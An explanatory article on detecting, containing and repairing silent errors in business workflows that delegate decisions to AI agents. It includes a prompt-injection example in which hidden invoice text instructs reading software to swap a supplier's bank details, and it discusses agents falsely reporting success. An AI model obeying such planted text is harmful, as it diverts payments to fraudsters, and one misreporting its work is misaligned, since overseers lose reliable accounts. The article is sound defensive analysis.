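# Error recovery and silent error propagation in systems that delegate decisions to AI components

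## What a silent error is and what recovery requires

Organisations increasingly delegate decisions to software built on language models, such as which invoice to pay, which customer gets a refund or which change goes into a program. Some of those decisions will be wrong. Error recovery is the work of finding the wrong ones, limiting the damage, repairing it and removing the cause. Computer engineers have practised it since the 1940s. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, recounts that parts were then so unreliable that designers duplicated them and compared the results. Dependability engineering, the field that grew out of that work, supplies most of the vocabulary. An AI component, meaning a model or agent whose output another part of the system acts on, fits the old framework fairly well, but its wrong answers often look just like its right ones.

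An imaginary accounts office pays 1,000 invoices a day through four AI steps. The read step turns the supplier's document into a record with a supplier name, an amount and an order number. The match step finds the purchase order for the invoice. The approve step decides whether the office owes the money, and the pay step sends it. Each step introduces an error in 0.5% of invoices, on top of any error it inherits from the step before. The 0.5% is an assumption, chosen to keep the sums easy.

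Now suppose an invoice for £1,840 arrives from Harlow Print, and the read step records the supplier as Harlow Paint, another firm the office buys from. Every field has the right format. The match step finds an open order with Harlow Paint for £1,900 and links it to the invoice. The £60 difference is within the approve step's tolerance, so the invoice passes, and the pay step sends £1,840 to Harlow Paint without any program crashing or any warning appearing.

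### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

Each step in the office could be either a single model call or an agent, a language model that acts in steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool here is a function that the office's programmers have made available, such as "look up an order" or "create a payment". Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* explains that the model returns a structured request and the developer's code runs the function. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the full exchange: the application sends the model a task and a list of tools, the model replies with a tool call, the application executes the code, and the output goes back to the model, which then writes its answer. The agent's only information about the order book is therefore the text that came back. If the lookup returned the wrong order, the agent has little other information to use unless it calls that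 tool again or calls a different one.

The ordinary program code that runs the agent, carries out its tool calls and returns the results is the harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives four conditions for one: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's limited working text; and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The last condition is the interesting one for recovery. A prompt that asks the model to double-check large amounts would not meet it, while a line of code that blocks any payment above £10,000 would. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes among a harness's functions when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures and when execution may stop. Much of an agent's capacity to recover thus sits in code that somebody has to write,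 and a better model does not supply it. (The word has a second use. An evaluation harness is the software that runs tests on an agent and grades the results.)

The harness also matters because an agent's account of its work can differ from what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript (the full record of what the agent wrote and did) from the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. De Macedo treats the false report of success as the central problem harnesses exist to solve, and recommends that ordinary code compare the claim with the real state. In the accounts office, this means checking the pay step's closing message against the bank's ledger.

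### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though the words are close to interchangeable in everyday English. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

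In the Harlow case, the fault is the read step's tendency to confuse near-identical names, which lies dormant on days when no invoice with such a name arrives. The error is the wrong name in the record, and the failure is the payment to the wrong firm. Many errors never cause a failure, because a later step overwrites the bad value or never uses it, or because the decision would have been the same anyway. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from e-commerce workflows, gives an example in which a tool reports an average watch time of 77 seconds instead of 64. Both values are above a 60-second threshold, so nothing downstream changes. A language-model judge rated 146 of the benchmark's 167 planted errors as serious enough to change the business result.

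Whether a problem counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, point out that a subsystem's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. A wrong supplier name is already a failure for the team that maintains the read step, but for the office it is an error that someone can still catch before a payment goes out. Errors also spread this way. One component's wrong output becomes a faulty input to the next component, which then produces an error of its own, and so on.

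A system can also follow its specification and still fail, if the specification was wrong. Suppose the office's rule is to approve any invoice within 5% of the order. A supplier who overbills by 4% every month gets paid every month, because the approve step is following the rule. Avižienis and colleagues note that people may recognise such failures only afterwards, through their consequences. An accuracy test that uses the same 5% rule as its answer key would score every one of those approvals as correct.

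### Wrong, misused or attacked

An AI component can make a mistake on ordinary input while doing the job it was meant for, as when the read step turns £1,840 into £1,480.

People can also use it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Suppose a short-staffed department head starts sending employees' expense claims through the approve step. Expense claims have no purchase orders, nobody tested the step on them, and it approves the same taxi fare twice. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of fault a deliberate but nonmalicious fault, in which an operator copes with an unforeseen situation or breaks a procedure without realising the damage it may cause. They add that people often recognise such faults only after a failure.

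An attacker can also steer the AI component. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any software that reads the page to replace the supplier's bank details. In dependability terms, this is a malicious external fault, which usually succeeds only if the system already has an internal fault, called a vulnerability. Here the vulnerability is that the read step treats text in a document as an instruction. The office can fix that, but the fraudster will try something else.

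All of these routes can lead to the same error, such as a wrong bank account in a supplier's record, and the route cannot be identified from the record alone. The difference matters both for removing the cause and for forecasting errors. A sample of ordinary invoices can be used to estimate the rate of honest mistakes, but it contains no expense claims and probably no invoices from fraudsters, who can look for the cases that the checks miss.

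### Silent, loud and latent errors

A silent error is a wrong result that arrives in the expected form, with no signal that anything is wrong. A loud error comes with such a signal, such as a timeout, an error message or an empty required field. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a silent error involving a user who mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After an update, the tool that summarises the user's interests returns "blockchain" instead of "local sports". The label is valid and plausible, and everything the agent recommends afterwards may be based on it.

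A latent error is one already in the system that nobody has found yet. "Silent" describes how an error arrives, and "latent" describes what people know about it. Silent errors are therefore latent until somebody finds them, but an error that triggers a warning can also be latent if the warning goes into a log that nobody reads. Avižienis and colleagues would count that error as detected because a message exists, but an organisation needs someone who can act on the error to know about it. The older literature uses "silent failure" differently, to mean that a system delivers nothing at all, which is far easier to notice than a wrong result.

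Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark to isolate the effect of the missing signal. They stopped recorded runs of nine workflows at chosen points and had ten recent models continue from identical histories with either the correct value, an obvious failure in its place, or a plausible wrong value (the silent error). The models completed 72–83% of tasks with the correct value, 51–56% with the obvious failure, and 28–40% with the silent error. The gap between the obvious failure and the silent error, about 21 percentage points overall, is roughly the effect of a warning, since the task and the means of recovery were the same in both.

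### Why silence is hazardous

The most direct danger is that later decisions depend on the error. Once the Harlow invoice has the wrong supplier name, the match step can work correctly and still pick the wrong order. An error near the start has more steps after it, and the results in *RITE* reflect this. Models flagged errors planted early in a workflow more often than those planted in the middle (26% against 18%), yet completed fewer of the tasks when the error came early (31% against 38%).

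Saltzer and Kaashoek describe an operator who runs the weekly payroll program twice by mistake and shreds the extra cheques. That removes the visible problem, but the database probably now holds wrong year-to-date tax figures for every employee. The longer an error goes undetected, the further it spreads and the harder it is to contain. A long delay also gives a second error time to occur before anyone has dealt with the first, and many safeguards can handle only one at a time.

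Meanwhile, the evidence of where the error began gets lost. Tracing the Harlow payment to its origin requires the original document, the read step's output and the version of the model that produced it. Suppliers replace documents, vendors update models, and a harness routinely condenses an agent's history to make room for new material. After a few months, the wrong name in the database may be the only remaining record of who sent the invoice.

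Trust also grows while errors stay silent. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and observe that the less provision one system makes for another's failures, the more it trusts that system, possibly without thought. A quarter without complaints looks the same whether the office made no errors or found none. A manager who assumes there were no errors will raise the approval limit and drop the weekly sample, which removes one of the few ways to find them.

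### The sequence: detect, contain, repair, remove the cause

Recovery from an error has four stages. First, a person or system detects the error. The organisation then contains it by stopping it from reaching further decisions or records, repairs the damage, and removes the cause so that the same error does not recur.

In the Harlow case, a check that compares the supplier's address with the one on file might detect the error, or Harlow Print's accountant might reveal it by telephoning after 45 days to ask about the money. The time to detection, which runs from when an error occurs until someone able to act knows of it, would be seconds with the check and six weeks with the phone call. Any detector can miss real errors or flag correct results. Its detection rate is the share of real errors it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct results it flags. Judging a detector requires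 both rates, because a check that flags every invoice detects every error but also flags every correct invoice.

In discussing containment, Saltzer and Kaashoek list four things a subsystem can do about an error inside it. It can mask the error by delivering a correct result anyway. It can report at its interface that the output is questionable, which they call fail-fast. It can stop completely. Or it can do nothing, in which case any of its outputs may be contaminated. A read step that returns "supplier uncertain: Harlow Print or Harlow Paint" is fail-fast, and on their definition it has not failed, provided its specification allows that answer. If the step does nothing about the error, the office gets a silent error. Masking can also hide a growing problem. If a retry quietly fixes every bad reading, nobody learns that bad readings are becoming more common, so Saltzer and Kaashoek advise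 that a fault-tolerant module should always report the errors it masks.

The right repair depends on what the error has affected. Rollback restores an earlier state, which works for the supplier field in the office's own database but not for £1,840 in somebody else's bank account. For the money, the office needs compensation, an action that offsets one it cannot reverse, such as a refund request. (*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* uses "compensation" more narrowly, to mean using redundant data to reconstruct a correct value.) A third option, described in the same work, is rollforward, which moves the system to a new state free of detected errors.

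Removing the cause is separate work, and it is easy to skip once the money is back. Avižienis and colleagues divide it into diagnosing the fault, isolating the faulty part, switching in a spare or reassigning that part's tasks, and updating the system's records to match. Maintenance then removes the fault itself. In the office, a clerk might read all Harlow invoices by hand until somebody has corrected the read step and tested it on similar names.

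### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

A component's accuracy measures how often it makes errors, not whether the system around it finds and repairs them in time. Suppose component A makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and the system repairs nine of them in time, while component B makes five and the system finds none. B makes half as many errors as A, but leaves five uncorrected compared with A's one.

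The *RITE* results suggest this worry is real. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest success rate of the ten models when every value was correct, 72%, but with silent errors it kept 51% of that performance, the second-best figure. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, succeeded on about 80% of tasks with correct values but kept only 35% of that performance, the worst figure.

A system can also succeed at one stage of recovery and fail at the next. When Zhang and colleagues planted a silent error, the models identified an anomaly and tried to address it in only 21–34% of runs. In those runs, they completed 39% of tasks if they did not call the source tool again and 66% if they did. Even with the second call, they failed about a third of the time, in some cases because the model retrieved the right value and then overrode it with a rule of its own. The test also made recovery easier than it would be with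 a lasting fault, because a repeated call to the original tool was designed to return uncorrupted data, while a tool with a lasting fault would return the same wrong value again. The workflows all come from one line of business and another language model graded the results, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the gaps between stages.

Agents sometimes recover from errors without outside help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recordings of agents that operated websites and desktop applications, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them, about half. In 172 of those recoveries, there was no identifiable moment at which the agent recognised the error; it carried on with the task and the problem went away. The recovery rate was 55% on the desktop and browser tasks and 33% on a separate set of web tasks, but the two sets used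 different models and harnesses, so the tasks alone may not explain the gap. A tally of mistakes counts an error that disappears the same as one that ends in a wrong payment, so to tell them apart, the office has to follow individual errors through the system and record where each one stopped.

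## Listing the delegated decisions and setting limits for each

The first step is to list every decision delegated to an AI component, because tracing an error through a system requires knowing where it might go. Each entry needs to state what the component decides, what feeds the decision, what acts on it, whether the organisation can undo the result, and who would notice if the decision were wrong. For the accounts office, the list might begin like this.

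| Decision | What feeds it | What acts on it | Can the office undo it? | Who would notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read: which supplier sent this? | The supplier's document | Match step | Yes, until payment | The unpaid supplier, after about 45 days |
| Read: which bank account is theirs? | The supplier's document | Supplier file, pay step | Yes, until payment | The unpaid supplier, after about 45 days |
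| Match: which order does this belong to? | The record, the order book | Approve step | Yes, until payment | A buyer who finds an order already billed |
| Approve: does the office owe this? | The record, the order | Pay step | Yes, until payment | Nobody, if the overcharge is within tolerance |
| Pay: send the money now? | The approval, the bank details | The bank | Only by asking for the money back | A clerk who checks the bank ledger at month-end |

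A useful test for including a step on the list is whether a different output would have changed what happened next. The read step belongs there because it decides who gets the money. An office that lists the approve and pay steps might well leave it out, since copying a page into a record looks like clerical work. A model that summarizes an agent's history belongs on the list too, because later decisions can't use whatever it leaves out.

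The fourth column shows that all the easy repairs are possible only until the pay step runs. The last column is the hardest to fill in honestly. "Someone in finance" is an adequate entry only if a particular person checks a particular thing on a particular day. Complaints are also an uneven source of information, since Harlow Print will phone about an unpaid invoice, but a supplier the office has paid twice may say nothing.

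### Failure mode and effects analysis

Once the office has listed the decisions, it can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to examine how each might go wrong. An analyst lists the ways each component can fail and how each failure would affect the rest of the system. In many versions, the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability, where a 10 for detectability means that existing checks would almost certainly miss the failure. The team multiplies the three scores and works on the failure with the highest product first. The two rows below show the read step with invented scores.

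| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a supplier with a similar name | One payment goes to another known firm, which will probably return it | 4 | 6 | 8 | 192 |
| Obeys hidden text and replaces a supplier's bank details | Every payment to that supplier goes to a fraudster | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |

The similar-name failure ranks first by the product but second by a rough estimate of its cost. Suppose a similar-name error happens once every working day and costs £30 in staff time and occasional unrecovered payments. Suppose the fraud happens once in two years, or about 500 working days, and diverts 20 payments of £7,500 before the real supplier asks about the missing money. The fraud then costs an average of £300 per working day, compared with £30 for the similar names.

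Multiplying the scores treats them as amounts, but they are only ranks. The similar-name failure is 500 times as frequent as the fraud, but its occurrence score is only three times as high. The fraud costs 5,000 times as much per event, but its severity score is only a little over twice as high. Scoring shrinks both gaps, but not necessarily in proportion, so the final ranking depends partly on how the scales were set.

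Multiplying the scores also lets a good score offset a bad one. If the office adds a check and lowers the fraud's detectability score from 9 to 3, the product falls to 54 and the row drops down the list, even though nobody has tested the check and a missed case would still cost £150,000. It is safer to sort the rows by severity first, to use real frequencies where the office has them, and to treat a detectability score as a guess until someone has planted errors and counted how many the check finds. For the fraud row, even a real frequency is a poor guide to future risk, because a fraudster who succeeds once will probably try again the next week.

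### A catalogue of agent failures

An FMEA needs a good list of failure modes. Engineers have decades of records on how valves fail, but much less on how agents fail. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 55 studies to list 36 types of exception, which it defines as anything that disrupts an agent's workflow. It groups them by which of 12 parts of the system goes wrong, such as the goal, the agent's memory, a tool or another agent. It also records whether each type arises while the agent is reasoning and planning, while it is carrying out the plan, or in either phase.

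Several of the types are silent errors. A tool can run normally and return a wrong answer, as when a search for papers from 2020 returns papers from 2024. A prompt can exceed the model's length limit, so that early instructions drop out without notice. An agent can retrieve a memory that is accurate but belongs to a different kind of task. In the office, it might handle a Harlow Print invoice using a procedure agreed for Harlow Paint. The categories overlap (two cover malformed output in similar terms), so the list works better as a checklist for an FMEA than as a scheme for counting errors.

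SHIELDA is also a design for handling exceptions as they occur. A classifier identifies the exception's type, phase and affected part, then looks up one of 48 predefined responses. Each response combines an immediate action (such as a retry), a decision about whether to continue, skip the step or abort, and a repair to the system's state. If the response fails, SHIELDA passes the problem to a person, another agent or a backup module.

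Zhou and colleagues tried the design on one case, with AutoPR, an agent that prepares code changes on GitHub. They asked it to add a certain user as a reviewer, and worded the request so that the agent would probably try to edit a protected file. It did, and GitHub refused the change. Retrying could not help, so the procedure traced the file's name from the error message back to the agent's original plan and told the agent to make a new plan that left such files alone. Diagnosing a planning mistake from an execution error is an advance on retrying. But the researchers simulated the logging component by reading the logs by hand, and GitHub reported its refusal explicitly, so the case provides no evidence about the silent error types on their list.

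Under the new plan, the agent created a text file addressed to the reviewer and added a line to the project's front page saying that a review had been requested. Zhou and colleagues count this as a success, but they had invented the reviewer's account name for the test, so nobody was going to carry out the review.

### Fault trees

FMEA usually covers failures one at a time, so it can miss harm that requires two together. In a fault tree, the analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, here "money goes to the wrong account", and works down to its possible causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together.

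In one branch of the office's fault tree, a payment goes wrong if the record contains the wrong bank details and the pay step uses them without checking the supplier file. If the pay step never checks the file, a single bad reading is enough. Single events that can cause a failure on their own are the first thing to look for in a fault tree. The office could remove this one by making the pay step take account numbers only from the supplier file, and by requiring a clerk to phone the supplier on the number already there before anyone changes the file, so that two things would have to fail before a payment went wrong.

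Analysts can also use fault trees to calculate probabilities, which is useful but can mislead. Suppose the office has two checks on supplier names, and each misses one wrong name in ten. Multiplying at the AND gate gives one in a hundred getting past both, but only if the misses are independent. If both checks compare the order with the record that the read step wrote, and neither uses the original document, they will tend to miss the same names, and the true figure could be close to one in ten. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. An analyst who draws a separate box for each check can overlook this problem unless the tree also shows what the checks share.

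### Unsafe control when nothing has broken

Harm can occur even when every component works as intended. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find these cases as well as ordinary component failures. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an AI component, issues commands to a process, receives feedback, and chooses its next command based on its current model of that process. The analyst identifies the losses to avoid, diagrams what controls what, and determines when each command would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe if it is missing, if issuing it causes harm, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. The analyst then works out what could cause each of these problems.

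The command "send payment" can pay the same invoice twice. For example, Harlow Print sends an invoice by email and by post, and two copies of the pay agent pick them up at the same moment. Each checks the ledger, which correctly shows that the office hasn't paid the invoice, and each sends £1,840. No component misread a document or returned a wrong value, so an FMEA of the individual parts could easily miss this failure. The remedy is a rule about how the agents interact. An agent must reserve an invoice before it checks the ledger, and only one agent can hold the reservation.

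Asking the same questions reveals other cases. The pay step might send money while a buyer is disputing the goods, or a day before a credit note arrives. A hold on a supplier might stay in place for weeks after the dispute ends.

STPA also applies to managers. A manager who raises the approval limit because few errors have come to light is a controller acting on poor feedback. Regularly checking a sample of decisions against the original documents would improve that feedback.

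STPA produces no probabilities, so it helps little in deciding which of two unsafe commands to deal with first, and its results depend on whether the diagram matches how people actually work. An office this size could reasonably apply STPA to every command that moves money or changes a shared record, use FMEA for the individual steps, and reserve fault trees for the one or two losses that would do serious harm.

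### How long an error may go unnoticed

After finding a hazard, the office must also work out how quickly it has to react. For each decision, the time to detect an error plus the time to respond must be less than the time the error takes to cause harm. Engineers who work on chemical plants and similar hazards call that last interval the process safety time.

Suppose a clerk starts checking a sample of the previous 24 hours' approvals at nine each morning and finishes by noon. In the worst case, the approve step makes a mistake just after nine. The next check starts 24 hours later, the clerk takes up to three hours to reach the error, and cancelling the payment takes another hour, for a total of 28 hours. If the pay step sends money within a minute of approval, the clerk can find wrong payments only after they have been made.

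The office could run an automatic check that finishes before the payment leaves. It could also lengthen the time to harm by holding each payment for more than 28 hours, which causes little trouble when invoices are due in a month. The hold has to cover weekends, because a mistake made just after nine on Friday may go unnoticed until noon on Monday, and a 28-hour hold would release the money on Saturday afternoon. Even a long enough hold protects only the invoices in the sample.

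One error can have several deadlines for correcting it. Wrong bank details may not cost anything until the payment goes out, but another agent can copy them into a second record within minutes. A hold on payments doesn't prevent that copying, so the office might also keep new bank details out of the supplier file until somebody has confirmed them.

Estimates of detection time are often optimistic, so it also helps to cap the damage. At 1,000 invoices in an eight-hour day, the office handles 125 an hour. If a model update makes 5% of them wrong and nobody notices for four hours, 25 wrong invoices go through, totalling £46,000 at £1,840 each. Capping the total that the pay step can send in an hour limits the loss even if detection takes longer than four hours.

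### Diagnostic coverage and its limits

IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, provides a measure of how much danger automatic checks catch. It separates safe failures from dangerous ones. For a valve that has to close in an emergency, closing without cause is a safe failure, if an annoying one, while sticking open is dangerous. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures, by rate, that automatic tests detect:

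diagnostic coverage = dangerous detected rate ÷ (dangerous detected rate + dangerous undetected rate)

If the read step makes 50 errors a quarter that could misdirect money, and automatic checks flag 45 of them, coverage is 90%. Spelling mistakes in a comments field count toward neither number.

The other five are the dangerous undetected failures. In a plant, such a failure stays hidden until a thorough test or an emergency reveals it. If these failures are rare, occur at a constant rate and are found only by a full test, each has been present, on average, for half the interval between tests when it is found. The probability that the protection is not working at a random moment is therefore roughly the dangerous undetected failure rate times half the test interval. With one such failure every ten years and a yearly test, that is 5%, and testing twice as often halves it. The same applies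 to the office's own checks. If a software update switches off the supplier-name check, the only sign is that its alerts stop.

The failure rates behind these sums suit physical parts, which fail at random and at a fairly steady rate. IEC 61508 classes software faults as systematic, meaning that they recur whenever the conditions that trigger them recur, and instead sets requirements for how people develop and test the software. A learned model's errors are closer to systematic faults. The read step may confuse Harlow Print with Harlow Paint nearly every time the name appears. If Harlow Print goes from one invoice a month to 40, the error rate rises even though the model has not changed. A second copy of the model, added as a backup, will probably make the same mistake.

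The type of input can also change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine that changes the format of the images a model receives. An error rate measured on the old images may not apply to the new ones.

The denominator in the formula is also a problem, because the office does not know how many silent errors it has missed. With a relay, engineers can list the ways it fails and test against the list. A claim of 90% coverage for an AI component means 90% of the errors that somebody thought to look for, with one month's invoices and one version of the model. Coverage is still worth measuring, provided the office measures it again whenever the invoices or the model change.

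### Matching oversight to the decision

No office can run every check on every decision. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025 by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, proposes three factors for deciding where automatic monitoring matters most: stakes (how serious the consequences of a failure could be), reversibility (how easily somebody can correct it), and affordances (what the agent's design lets it do). An agent that chooses and combines its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions can fail in more ways than one that follows a fixed sequence of steps with a fixed set of tools.

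This scheme treats financial transactions, deletions and outgoing messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. The higher an agent scores on any of the factors, the more it needs monitoring that can halt it or call in a person while it is still working. Because no single control catches everything, the report recommends controls before an action, during it and across several steps. It also notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss the failures that matter.

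The pay step is easy to rate because it has high stakes, is irreversible and has few affordances. It should get a check before each payment, a hold and an hourly cap. The read step is harder to rate because it involves both summarising content, which Partnership on AI lists as low-stakes, and access to financial data, which it lists as high-stakes. More importantly, rating the read step alone ignores that its output ends up in a payment. It makes more sense to give each decision the rating of the most serious decision that relies on it, unless there is an independent check between them. The "what acts on it" column shows what relies on each decision.

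Limits cover only the failures that somebody foresaw. Srikumar, lead author of the 2025 report, argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that monitoring is needed for the failures nobody predicted. Monitoring requires records, and a later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, finds that current agent frameworks do not consistently produce the ones businesses need. Before an office fills in the last column of its list, it should therefore check that whoever is supposed to notice an error will have records to look at.

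### What EU law requires

The law also sets requirements for some uses. The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants but probably not software that pays suppliers.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with oversight measures that match each system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse a decision, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Article sets no detection rate or time limit, so an overseer with all these powers could still miss most errors, as people who check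 machines often do. The office has to fill that gap with its own calculation of time to harm.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The suggested means include backups and fail-safe plans. Systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence their future inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. It is unclear whether this duty covers an agent whose model never changes but which saves notes and reads them later. The hazard is much the same, because one wrong supplier name in the notes can affect every later invoice, so a cautious builder would treat the two alike.

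Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the Commission's *Article 73* page, the report is due as soon as the provider has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and at most 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because all these periods run from awareness, a silent error that nobody finds never triggers a deadline. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. An engineer rushing to fix the model could easily break that rule, so the recovery plan should specify who saves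 a copy of the system and who informs the authorities.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

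Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the amendment does not postpone. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands, and on that reading the duty to report incidents already applies. But the amendment postpones the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is unclear who must report incidents before December 2027.

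## Estimating how errors build up over many steps

To choose a hold or an hourly cap, the office needs to know roughly how many wrong decisions to expect. The usual starting point is a very simple model. Suppose a task takes n steps, each step is right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and nobody corrects anything. The task succeeds only if every step is right, so the probabilities multiply:

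probability of success = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

To find how long a task can be and still succeed with some chosen probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms. That gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% step accuracy, a task of 69 steps has an even chance of success, and at 99.9%, so does a task of 693 steps. When step accuracy is close to 100%, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula and draws the optimistic conclusion that a gain that looks tiny on a single-step test can allow much longer tasks. But an even chance is a low standard. If the task has to succeed 99% of the time, it can have only ten steps at 99.9% step accuracy.

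In the accounts office, if each of the four steps is 99.5% accurate, about 98% of invoices (0.995⁴) get through all four without an error. Of 1,000 invoices a day, about 20 end up with an error, or about 400 in a month of 20 working days.

With so few steps, assuming that errors are independent does limited harm. The number of faulty invoices a day must lie between five, if every step fails on the same invoices, and 20, if no two steps fail on the same invoice. Over 100 steps with a 1% error rate, the same reasoning allows a success rate anywhere from 0% to 99%, so the model's estimate of 37% depends almost entirely on the errors being independent.

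### Adding repair

If a check catches a share d of the errors and somebody fixes each one at once, the error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − d), and step accuracy becomes 1 − e(1 − d). With e at 1% and 100 steps, a check that catches 90% of errors raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%. In the office, the same check after every step would cut faulty invoices from 20 a day to two.

Only the product e(1 − d) matters here, so detection matters as much as accuracy. A check that catches 90% of errors helps as much as a model that makes a tenth as many. The same increase in d also removes a larger share of undetected errors when d is already high. Raising d from 90% to 95% halves the errors that get through, while raising it from 10% to 15% removes about 6% of them.

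The formula assumes that every repair works and that false alarms do no harm, but neither assumption is safe. In the *RITE* tests, models that noticed a silent error and called the tool again still failed about a third of the time. If a share r of repairs works, d becomes d × r. With d at 90% and r at two-thirds, success over 100 steps falls from 90% to 67%.

False alarms can do even more damage, because there are so many more correct results to flag. Suppose the check flags a share f of correct results, and a share b of the needless repairs that follow break something. The full error rate per step is then

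e(1 − d × r) + (1 − e) × f × b

Suppose the original check, with d at 90% and every real error it catches repaired, also has a 5% false alarm rate. If one in ten needless repairs spoils a good result, success over 100 steps drops from 90% to 55%. A model that tries to fix answers that are already right can easily do this much harm.

### Do errors have to compound?

Sinha and colleagues note that their assumptions of a constant error rate and no correction resemble those in a 2023 slide deck by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. One slide is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes its output one piece at a time, each conditioned on the pieces before it. LeCun argues that if each piece has a fixed chance of being wrong, however small, the chance that the whole answer is right shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer.

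Immediate repair slows the fall of pⁿ, but pⁿ still shrinks towards zero as long as e(1 − d) is above zero. If errors can be repaired at later steps, the share of work that is right levels off above zero. Suppose that at each step, right work goes wrong with probability e and wrong work is put right with probability c. Over time the two flows balance, so e times the share that is right equals c times the share that is wrong, and the share that is right settles at c ÷ (e + c). With e at 1% and c at 10%, that share is 91% after either 100 steps or 10,000, whereas pⁿ is 37% after 100 steps and practically zero after 10,000.

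In Duan and colleagues' recordings, agents recovered from about half of their errors, which is direct evidence against the assumption of no correction. But c can be above zero only while the information needed for the repair still exists and the action is still reversible. LeCun's argument is therefore strong for payments, deletions and sent messages, but much weaker for work that can still be corrected.

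### Errors that make further errors likelier

The error rate may also change as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task simple enough that errors could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They scored each update separately, so a model that correctly added 46 to a wrong total got credit for that turn.

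All but the smallest models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, completed fewer than 15 turns before its chance of an error-free run fell below half. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models were also almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, but their accuracy fell over successive turns when they had to keep a running total.

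Accuracy might have fallen because the history had grown too long or because the models were influenced by their own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still somewhat below its starting level, which suggests that length had some effect. Larger models lost less accuracy under this condition, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, even in larger models. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

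Qwen3 models that reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the task right rather than to continue the text, or because the harness removed old reasoning from the history, so each turn started afresh. The reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary Gemma3 models prompted to think step by step still did worse as the planted errors increased, even with such reasoning in their histories.

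For an office using a current reasoning model, the basic self-conditioning effect may therefore be small. But the experiment covers only one family of reasoning models on an artificial sum, and a real agent often has to refer back to its earlier work. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of them looked like self-conditioning. These judgements rest on messy records, so they are much weaker evidence than the results from the planted histories.

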